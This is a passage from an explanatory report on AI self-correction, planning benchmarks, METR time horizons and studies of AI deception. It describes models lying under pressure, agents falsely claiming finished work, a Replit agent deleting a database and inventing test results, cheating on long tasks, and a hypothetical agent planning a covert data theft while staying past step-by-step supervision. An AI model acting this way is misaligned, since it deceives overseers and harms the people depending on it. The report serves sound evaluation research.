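On trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of users' errors but only 42.7% of its own, a blind spot of 57%. Of the other two question sets, one contains mistakes that GPT-4.1 inserted into school arithmetic solutions, and the other contains mistakes that models made while solving mathematics problems.

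| Model | Trivial questions | Inserted mistakes | Real mistakes | Average blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 97% | 89% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% | 63% | 79% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 69% | 32% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 33% | 34% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (a reasoning model) | 11% | −3% | −5% | 1% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average. In tests that inserted mistakes into the models' own answers, for example, average accuracy rose from 18% to 80%.

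Tsui concludes that these models can correct such errors but do not use this ability, which makes the blind spot a failure of elicitation. The effect of "Wait" is good evidence for this, because the word doesn't indicate where the error is or how to fix it. Tsui also found that two small models' internal activity differed between the two versions. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activity towards the pattern for a user's error raised its accuracy after inserted mistakes from 2% to as much as 31%.

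However, the blind spot does not show how often models could correct the errors they make in everyday use. When Tsui put real errors from three small models in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to recognize the rest. The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so it can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one.

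Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment but counted a correction only if the model explicitly named the wrong claim and rejected it. They asked models to audit their reasoning, and either left the wrong claim in that reasoning or repeated it as a message from a user, a tool's output or a stored memory. Moving the claim outside the model's reasoning raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points in the 10 of 12 comparisons where the change was statistically significant. But it made little difference to the final answers, because models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. Someone supervising a model by reading its reasoning could therefore believe a wrong claim that the model had dropped.

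These results suggest giving a model its own draft as if someone else had written it. *Cross-Context Review* proposes doing this in a new session. The model may then be more willing to criticize the draft, but it will still lack any knowledge it was missing. Lu and colleagues also found that models tend to accept wrong answers whose reasoning resembles their own.

### What reinforcement learning changed

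Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer even if it makes a mistake and recovers along the way. Older training examples were mostly polished answers without mistakes to correct. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several training sets. The typical example in ordinary sets had none, while the typical example had 30 in one set written by reasoning models and 170 in another.

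After an error of its own, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 12% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 84% of the time with it on. With the mode off and the word "Wait" added, it did so 87% of the time.

Reinforcement learning on the model itself may not be necessary for self-correction. Tsui reduced Llama 3.1 8B's blind spot by 76% by training it on 5,306 examples of a reasoning model's work. But the kind of example seems to matter, since *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on artificially inserted errors did not work.

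The 2023 claim is therefore no longer true of models in general, but some of the newest models still spoil correct answers when they review them. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen recent models to choose between designs for a computer system with the help of a flawed simulator. The flaw made the simulator recommend the wrong design in half of the problems, but its recommendation was still right in the other half. The models then reviewed their choices without being told whether they were correct.

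The review led GPT-5.6 Sol to correct 31 wrong choices and abandon 10 right ones, a gain of 12 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and abandoned 15, a gain of only one point. The strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, improved mainly by returning to good recommendations they had rejected. The models found it easier to identify a flaw in the simulator than to judge whether it mattered. Across all the models, about a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design.

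The review tested more than reflection, because the models could open files they had skipped the first time and the instructions drew their attention to the simulator's limitations. Hwang and colleagues also did not compare the review with a fresh second attempt, so some of the gain may have come from extra computation.

### Errors over a long task

Self-correction matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step has an independent 1% chance of an error, and any unrepaired error ruins the task. The chance of success is 0.99^100, or 37%. If the system catches and repairs 80% of its errors, the chance of an unrepaired error falls to 0.2% per step and the chance of success rises to 82%. The length of task that the system has an even chance of completing rises from 69 steps to about 346, so better self-correction can greatly extend a model's time horizon.

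Even a small tendency to spoil correct steps can cancel this gain. If the system still repairs 80% of its errors but also spoils 1% of its correct steps, the chance of success is 30%, lower than without self-correction.

Real errors are not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes how a model's earlier errors can lead to later ones, for example when it misjudges its progress because its own record contains mistakes. The paper estimates that this kind of problem occurred in roughly 20% to 48% of failures on three benchmarks for agents, though it was often hard to tell whether a given step was wrong. Repairing an error early may therefore prevent later ones.

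By the same arithmetic, self-correction would raise a criminal's chance of completing a 100-step attack on the hospital's network from 37% to 82%. Attackers may gain less if their mistakes alert the defenders, because fixing a mistake doesn't cancel the alarm. Similarly, noticing the error in Planner's schedule in hour seven would not restore the hospital's backup.

### Mistaken facts and mistaken aims

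The experiments above mostly concern mathematics, logic and facts, where there is a right answer. A system good at correcting such errors might also correct a mistaken aim, but that depends on the standard it uses to judge itself.

Suppose the hospital's agent wants to do what the manager wants but wrongly believes that she cares most about speed. Ordinary self-correction helps with this kind of factual mistake. If the agent learns, from her old emails or by asking her, that she would accept any delay to protect the backup, it has a reason to change its plan.

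Suppose the agent has learned to aim for a status page that reports success, as in the earlier example. It may know that the manager cares about the records themselves, but this gives it no reason to change its aim. When it checks its work, it checks only the page. Better self-correction would make it better at producing a false page, and it might treat the manager's attempts to change its aim as another obstacle.

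One objection is that people sometimes revise their aims by reflecting on them. A man who values both honesty and his reputation may notice that he has been lying to protect his reputation, and decide to stop. An AI system with several aims might notice such a conflict too. But noticing the conflict doesn't settle which aim to revise, and the man could instead have decided to care less about honesty.

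Self-correction could still improve the behaviour of a system whose aims are mostly good. A model that generally avoids helping with crimes might begin to answer a harmful request, notice that it is helping with a crime, and stop. Reconsidering would help it act on an aim it already has. If the model instead aimed to help the criminal, reconsidering would be more likely to lead it to fix a mistake in the instructions it was giving.

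## Planning and carrying plans out

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In the field of automated planning, each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can be taken, and effects, which are the changes it makes.

Suppose there are three blocks on a table, with C on top of A and B on its own. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Each move takes one block with nothing on top and puts it on the table or on another block with nothing on top.

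| Move | Precondition | Blocks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| C to the table | Nothing is on C | A, B and C all on the table |
| B onto C | Nothing is on B or C | B on C, with A on its own |
| A onto B | Nothing is on A or B | A on B, and B on C |

The first move achieves neither half of the goal, but starting with either half fails. Putting B on C first leaves A under both blocks. If C is moved aside and A is put on B, B can't be moved onto C until A is removed.

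A program can check such a plan exactly. It replays the moves, confirming that each one's preconditions hold and updating the state, then compares the final state with the goal. Researchers therefore don't need a fallible evaluator to measure how well a model generates plans. They usually write the tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) and check the plans with a program called VAL.

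As with formal proofs, the check is only as reliable as the description of the task. If nobody had recorded that the old server held the only backup, VAL could accept Planner's schedule.

### From "can't plan" to rivalling planners

In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, a benchmark of formal planning tasks for language models. Its block puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, but models at the time could not solve them reliably. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues stated in the title of a 2024 paper that language models can't plan but can help with planning.

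When a model did solve a puzzle, it might have been recalling similar ones from its training data. Researchers test for this by replacing every name, such as "stack" or "block", with a random string. The rules stay the same and a conventional planning program does equally well, but a model gets less help from what it has read about stacking blocks. Some early models could not solve any of the renamed tasks.

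The strongest language models can now plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new tasks from eight domains of a 2023 planning competition in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since revised to include newer models. The domains included stacking blocks, running a lift, delivering packages and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Some tasks had hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

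Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked the models' plans. For comparison, the researchers gave three classical planners, which are programs that search systematically for a plan, up to 30 minutes per task.

| System | Tasks solved | Tasks solved after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
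| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's narrow lead depends on the choice of domains. It solved 21 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in the sandwich domain, and without that domain it would have finished 10 tasks behind. In a domain about directing planetary rovers, it solved 16 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 31.

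Replacing the names in the puzzles with random ones reduced the number GPT-5 solved by about a quarter, but the number Gemini 3.1 Pro solved by only 6%. In four of the eight domains, Gemini's chain of thought showed that it often recognized a familiar puzzle despite the new names, so memory may still have helped. In the other four, where this didn't happen, the number it solved fell only from 141 to 134, so recognizing the puzzle can't explain most of its success.

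GPT-5's longest valid plan had 1,729 steps, but a long plan may not require much foresight. In the block tasks, the Gemini models often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the towers from the bottom up. This method works for any number of blocks, so it tests keeping careful track of the blocks more than looking ahead. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage there.

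The models also need far more computing resources than the classical planners, which typically solved tasks within seconds on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialized chips.

### Models that use a planner

A language model can also translate a problem into PDDL and have a classical planner search for a plan. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* compares the two approaches on PlanBench. In the version with a planner, the model could revise its translation after seeing error messages.

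| PlanBench tasks | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Renamed blocks | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Renamed logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

GPT-5.4's low scores without a planner are surprising, because the older GPT-5 solved much larger tasks in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. The prompts or the amount of reasoning may have differed. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5-mini, rather than VAL, marked these plans. When it marked GPT-5.4's unaided plans repeatedly, the scores differed by only 6 to 10 percentage points, too little to explain the gap, but it may have been consistently biased. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of what GPT-5.4 can do alone.

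In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the finished plans in a simulator. On 106 problems, their system with a planner succeeded 89.6% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the best method without one.

A planner doesn't help if the model describes the problem wrongly. In one of Laule and colleagues' domains, a robot moves rings between pegs. Models often overlooked that it can't take a ring from underneath another, so the planner returned a valid plan for the wrong problem. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on hard Sokoban puzzles, which involve pushing boxes through corridors, fell from 78% to 20% when it used a planner.

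Good classical planners are free to download, so a model that plans badly could still help someone produce a workable attack by describing the problem accurately enough for a planner to solve. Tests of dangerous planning should therefore include the tools a criminal could use.

### From a plan to a finished task

In these formal tasks, the planner knows the whole starting state and every action works as described. The hospital's staff can't count on either. They have to keep to the schedule for a whole weekend, change it if a copy fails on Saturday, and find out things that Planner didn't know, such as which server holds the backup. Preparing for every possibility soon becomes impractical, since ten unknown yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations. People and AI agents usually plan a little, look at the result, and plan again.

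A system can be good at making plans and bad at carrying them out. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on AI agents and distinguished faulty plans from failures that appear as tasks get longer. It illustrates faulty plans with a travel benchmark on which GPT-4 produced an acceptable itinerary only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual requirements far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and adding formal checkers raised the best result to about 65%.

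Albayaydh and colleagues suggest that satisfying many requirements together is a distinct capability, but the gap between meeting each requirement and meeting all of them could come from multiplying probabilities alone. A model with an independent 60% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten only 0.6% of the time.

Agents seem to fail differently on longer tasks. Agents that completed 40% to 50% of short web tasks completed fewer than 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer interaction. They could still read the information they needed, but they lost track of the objective or repeated the same actions. A better initial plan might not have helped. Much of this evidence comes from older models, so it is better evidence that planning and carrying out a plan can be separate skills than of how often current agents fail.

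### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how well AI agents complete long tasks is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to attempt it, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. It fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = σ(a(log₂ h − log₂ t))

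Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and a sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so an agent may do much better on some than on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours when METR first measured it. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

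*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates of time horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 (after METR revised its tasks) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. But the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had little evidence for an upper limit. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

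In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker at those requiring judgement than at coding.

The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

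Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

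Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that many jobs need more than a 50% chance of success. Suppose an agent has a 12-hour horizon and a is 0.7. By the formula, it would succeed at 80% of 3-hour tasks but reach 99% only on tasks of about 8 minutes. METR says it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately, so the 8-minute figure only illustrates how much the horizon depends on the required reliability.

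METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that, as METR acknowledges, very few of its original tasks penalize mistakes. In the hospital's move, a mistake such as wiping the wrong server can't be undone.

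In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents' time horizons on real work inside those companies are far shorter than METR's figures suggest. This is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of work in any job, but it doesn't contradict the results METR got on its own tasks.

### What makes a horizon longer

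An agent's ability to complete long tasks combines knowledge of the subject, planning, keeping to the plan, replanning and self-correction. In 2025, METR thought agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps. That narrows the problem down, but an agent could get better at stringing actions together in several ways.

In the earlier example of a task with a 1% chance of an error at each step, better planning might halve the number of errors, while better self-correction might leave the number unchanged but repair half of them. Either would double the length of task that the agent has an even chance of completing, so the horizon would be the same in both cases. The hospital would much prefer the better planner, because an error may do harm before it is repaired.

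Better software around a model can also lengthen its measured horizon while the model stays the same. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress came from code interpreters, checking programs and similar tools. Cheating can lengthen the horizon too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says that, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes to be illegitimate. METR checks for cheating before it publishes, but any it missed would make an agent look better at long tasks than it is.

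### Long plans and hidden plans

Long-range planning adds to risk because a system can take steps now whose purpose becomes clear only later, like moving C to the table in the block puzzle. An agent on the hospital's network might ask for permission to reset passwords on Monday, shorten the time the network keeps its logs on Wednesday, and copy patient records on Saturday. The first two steps have innocent explanations, so a supervisor who judges actions one at a time might approve both. A good planner can also look for another way to reach its goal when someone blocks the first.

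Poor execution gives some protection, since an agent that forgets its objective after a few hours can't easily carry out a scheme that takes months. This protection weakens as agents become able to work on longer tasks, and an agent that keeps notes can resume an old plan.

An agent could do the same harm without a plan. If extra permissions have usually helped it finish its tasks, it may collect them out of habit and misuse them when an opportunity arises. Its actions from Monday to Saturday could look the same as those of an agent that had planned the theft from the start.

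Testers could tell the two apart by changing the opportunity and seeing whether the earlier steps change. If the agent wanted the permissions only to copy the records, it should stop asking for them once it learns that the records are no longer on the network. An agent acting out of habit would probably keep asking. Early actions alone can mislead, as the Gemini models' method with blocks shows. Putting every block on the table is a sensible start whatever the goal, so testers can learn little from it about what the model intends to build.

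Stronger evidence of planning would be an agent making a sacrifice that helps it only later, such as giving up an easy success on Monday to keep the access it needs on Saturday. To show that the plan was covert, testers would also need evidence that the agent concealed its purpose, for example by giving a false reason for a request.

A chain of thought that sets out the scheme would be strong evidence that the model had a plan, but not finding one would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because models can do some reasoning without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon without a chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

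Researchers could also look for signs of Saturday's step in the model's internal activity on Monday. If they found any, they would have to alter that activity and see whether the agent still asked for the passwords, since the model might represent the step without intending to take it.

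## Deceiving and detecting deception

A covert plan works only while the people who could stop it believe something false. Deceiving someone means causing them to have a false belief for a purpose, and it takes several skills. Suppose the hospital's agent has lost some patient records during the move and wants to hide this. It has to work out what the manager already knows, such as whether she has seen the error log, and choose what to tell her and what to leave out. If a nurse asks about a missing file on Monday, its answer has to fit what it told the manager on Sunday. It also has to judge from their replies whether they believe it, so it can change its story if they don't.

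A system might write a convincing false report but contradict it the next day. Most of the skills used in deception also have honest uses. A teacher has to work out what a pupil wrongly believes before correcting it, and a good witness gives a consistent account. Developers would therefore find it hard to remove the ability to deceive without making a model less useful.

Deception also differs from error. In this table, the copy of the records has failed.

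| What the agent believes | What it tells the manager | What this is |
|---|---|---|
| The copy succeeded | The copy succeeded | An error |
| The copy failed | The copy succeeded | A lie |
| The copy failed | The copy ran overnight | An omission, and deceptive if the agent means to mislead her |
| The copy failed | The copy failed | An honest report |

Nobody can observe a model's purpose directly, so Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, looks for a systematic pattern of behaviour that creates false beliefs in others and benefits the deceiver. By this standard, a hallucination is an error rather than deception, because the model makes up a false statement without any such pattern. A model that can produce the pattern is capable of deception, whether or not it tends to deceive.

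### Tricking a burglar

In July 2023 Hagendorff tested ten models on short stories about false beliefs. In one, a burglar asks which room contains an expensive object, and the model has to point to a room, deceiving him if it points to the wrong one. In a harder version, the model is told that the burglar expects a trick, so it has to point to the right room to make him look in the wrong one.

GPT-4 chose the deceptive option in 98% to 100% of the simple tasks, while older models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the harder tasks, GPT-4 scored only 12% in one version and 62% in another. The 12% is far worse than guessing, which suggests the model often used the simple trick where it would backfire. When the prompt told it to reason step by step about what everyone knew, the scores rose to 70% and 73%.

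GPT-4 failed the harder tasks even though it could follow who believed what. On separate questions about where a forewarned person would look, it was right at least 95% of the time. Modelling a belief and using it to deceive were therefore different skills for this model, at least without a chain of thought. Across the ten models, the two skills correlated at 0.61 to 0.67 on the simple tasks, but ten models are too few for a precise estimate.

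These tests measured capability, because the stories supplied the motive by saying that the model wanted to stop the burglar. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) stresses that such results do not show a deceptive aim arising in the model. When Hagendorff removed the burglar and the motive, GPT-4 and ChatGPT still gave the misleading answer 17% of the time. He takes this as a sign of slight misalignment, but a wrong answer that serves no purpose could also be an error. A prompt that encouraged unethical strategies raised GPT-4's rate of misleading answers from 0.4% to 60% in one task and from 23% to 91% in the other. The model was the same throughout, so the prompt changed what it tended to do.

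### MASK

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from truthfulness by comparing what a model says with what it believes. The paper defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it has no reason to lie.

Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers first give the model a prompt that pressures it to state something false, for example in a press statement. They then ask about the same fact three times neutrally, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions to check that the model's belief is stable. Another model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, and a belief counts as an inaccuracy if it contradicts the facts.

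Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of the examples and Grok 2 in 63%. To check that the benchmark was detecting lies and not misunderstandings, the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdicts 84% of the time.

Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Ren and colleagues concluded that larger models knew more but were no more honest. The negative correlation is weaker evidence that larger models were less honest, because the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, and a model with no stable belief can't lie. Suppose a small model has a stable belief in 50% of the examples and a large one in 90%, and each lies in half of those cases. The small model scores 75% and the large one 55%, although they are equally prone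 to lie when they have a stable belief. The researchers did find that larger models had consistent beliefs more often.

Later scores show that capable models don't inevitably lie under pressure. Honesty scores on the benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, range from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% with extended reasoning, while DeepSeek V3 scored 45%. More reasoning doesn't explain the difference, because although Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher with it (82% compared with 72%), o3-mini scored between 47% and 50% at every reasoning setting.

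A model can score 96% on MASK without telling the truth 96% of the time, because the score also counts responses that are evasive or come from models without a clear belief. Scale Labs reports that these make up about 25% to 35% of responses. Some prompts are direct requests for a false statement, so MASK partly measures whether a model refuses bad instructions. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that only a few of the frontier models released after the benchmark had reported results on it. It is therefore unclear whether the 2025 correlations hold among the newest models.

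### Catching a lie

Producing a deceptive statement is a kind of generation, and detecting one is a kind of evaluation. The evaluator is at a disadvantage here, because a liar has no reason to share what it knows. By analogy with item response theory, the chance that a lie succeeds could be written as

P(lie succeeds) = σ(d − e)

where d is the liar's skill and e the evaluator's. If both skills rise by the same amount, lies succeed as often as before. If each generation of models adds 1 to d and only 0.5 to e, the success rate rises from 50% to 88% in four generations. For a person supervising these models without help, e may hardly rise at all.

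*An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception* (Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse, 2024) tested how well GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2 could deceive and detect deception. Each model judged whether answers to exam questions were correct, then judged them again after reading another model's argument for the wrong verdict. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from nearly 70% to 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

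More capable evaluators were slightly better at resisting deception. Merely stating that an answer was correct or incorrect easily fooled the smallest Llama model, but GPT-3.5 was much harder to fool that way.

More capable deceivers appeared to be less successful, with a correlation of −0.87 between capability and the rate of deception. But GPT-3.5 failed to argue for the wrong verdict in 16% of cases, compared with about 5% for the other models. Excluding such cases weakened the correlation to −0.46, with a wide margin of error. A model that refuses to deceive may still be capable of it, so the stronger correlation mostly reflects propensity. When the deceiver had to argue for a wrong answer, its instructions also said that answer had been proved correct. A model that believed this was mistaken rather than deceptive, even if its argument was misleading.

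*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) measured both deception and its detection in 100 games of Werewolf, in which two werewolves hide among six other players. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged its honesty. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no declared winner.

The players were poor at detecting deception. The paper reports their accuracy as 52%, but its counts of right and wrong judgements give 57%. About 72% of the judgements concerned statements that the speaker had labelled deceptive, so a player who called everything deceptive would have been right more often. The players' suspicion scores were slightly informative, since a deceptive statement had a 55% to 58% chance of drawing more suspicion than an honest one.

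The labels are a weak standard because villagers called 71% of their own statements deceptive and werewolves 76%. Villagers apparently counted hedging and ordinary caution as deception. The paper's abstract also gives a deception rate for werewolves of only 31% of turns, which doesn't match its table. Because the study doesn't compare models of different strength, it can't show whether the skills improve together.

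Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had Llama 3.2 play 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, in which impostors secretly kill crewmates. Impostors mostly gave vague answers and rarely told outright lies. They deceived more when under suspicion, but deceiving more was not reliably linked to winning. The impostors' frequent wins are therefore weak evidence of skilful deception, especially as the rules make the crew's job harder.

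In other settings models may rely more on false statements. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that models tend to treat deception as saying something false, perhaps because developers often define honesty as factual accuracy. A test for false statements alone would catch this kind of deception but miss most of what the impostors did.

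Milkowski and Weninger also describe an earlier Among Us study by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in which reasoning models were often better at producing deception than at detecting it. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), stronger models deceived better in another game, Hoodwinked, mainly because they argued more persuasively. Together with the 2024 study, these results suggest that both skills improve with general ability, though detection may improve more slowly. The evidence is thin, because none of the three studies measured both skills in a wide range of models while making sure every model tried its best to deceive.

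An evaluator can examine more than a model's statements. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models, and some of the detectors used the model's internal activity or its chain of thought. They worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71, possibly because such models have clearer beliefs to contradict. But they did much worse on models that researchers had trained to deceive. Those models are closer to the case supervisors worry about than models that lie because a prompt told them to.

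### Deception without an instruction to deceive

Two studies from autumn 2026 looked at how often recent models deceive when nobody tells them to. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts and tools, but one adds pressure, a reward, a chance to escape checks, or a conflict between goals. For example, a tool might report that a file doesn't exist, and the researchers would see whether the agent claimed to have downloaded it. Claude Fable 5 judged the results, and its verdicts matched people's in 97 of 100 cases.

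The table shows how often five of the models deceived, first without and then with the added inducement.

| Model | Using tools | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 2% → 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% → 55% | 5% → 40% | 3% → 99.6% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5% → 27% | 2% → 11% | 33% → 94% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% → 81% | 4% → 22% | 22% → 99% |

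Some of the false reports in long tasks may be errors, since an agent can lose track of a correction it received earlier. But forgetting can't easily explain why Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3% to almost 100% when the facts stayed the same.

Xu and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks for similar work. More capable models tended to deceive less when using tools and slightly more when coding. In long tasks, most rates were too close to 100% to show a trend. Models of similar capability also deceived at widely different rates. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar benchmark scores for long tasks, but with an inducement one deceived almost twice as often as the other.

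Stronger temptation sometimes produced less deception. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 59% of tasks with one inducement and 19% with four, while its refusals rose from 24% to 57%. The combined inducements may have made the invitation to deceive so obvious that the model refused. A test with obvious temptations could therefore miss deception that subtler temptations would produce.

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) placed four agents in a game with four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is a "death room". An agent gets 2 points for having a food room to itself, 1 for sharing with one other, nothing for sharing with more, and −1 for entering the death room. Only one agent knows which room is the death room, and it is told that this knowledge is secret. It can warn the others and still get the highest score.

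Each of eight models played the informed agent 49 times. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of its games, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in all of theirs. More capable models in the same family were not more honest. GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than Terra but deceived the others in 90% of its games. Of the three Claude models, Claude Sonnet 5 is the least capable and deceived the others least often, in 59% of its games.

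These rates depend on a broad definition of deception that includes keeping quiet. Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent or endorsed a plan that sent someone to the death room. The two most capable Claude models usually did something worse: they proposed the death room to another agent. A false statement was the main form of deception in only one of the 392 games, so a test that counted only lies would have found almost no deception.

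When the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew where the death room was, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate dropped from 90% to zero. But false statements replaced silence as the main form of deception in 42 games, usually because the informed agent denied knowing anything when the others asked.

Honest warnings didn't help much when other agents doubted them. In the original game, agents that questioned an honest warning entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those that didn't. An evaluator that rejects too many true statements can therefore also do harm.

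The two studies also rank models differently. With inducements, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived less often than Terra in two of Xu and colleagues' three kinds of task, but far more often in Four Bridges. How often a model deceives seems to depend heavily on the situation, so one test can't establish that a model is honest in general.

### From games to real use

Comparing two versions of the same task can show that a reward or a lack of checks makes deception more likely. But the rate of deception in everyday use also depends on how often people create similar conditions, so such a test doesn't measure it.

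If 1% of an agent's real tasks contained an inducement like those in DecepEval, and GPT-5.6 Sol deceived at the rates in the table for using tools, it would deceive in about 2.5% of all tasks. If half of the tasks contained an inducement, it would deceive in about 20%. Nobody has measured how common such inducements are in real work.

Bluffing is an accepted part of Werewolf and Among Us, and Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model may take deception less seriously when it treats the setting as a game. This could easily make their rates of covert behaviour too high. A model may also recognise that it is in a test, which they expect to reduce covert behaviour and make the rates too low.

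Some evidence comes from settings closer to ordinary work. Casey and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Smyth and colleagues in which agents that had to review a set of files skipped some of them in most runs, and in most of those cases claimed to have finished or concealed the gap. Xu and colleagues cite a user of the coding service Replit who reported that its agent deleted a live database and invented data and test results to hide failures. One user's report can't show how common such behaviour is. In both cases, though, someone could compare the agent's account with the files. The hospital can do the same by opening a sample of the copied records instead of judging whether the agent sounds honest.

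## Knowing when one is being tested

Hospital staff learn little from checking a sample of the copied records if the agent knows in advance which ones they will check. Developers face the same problem when a model can distinguish their tests from real use.

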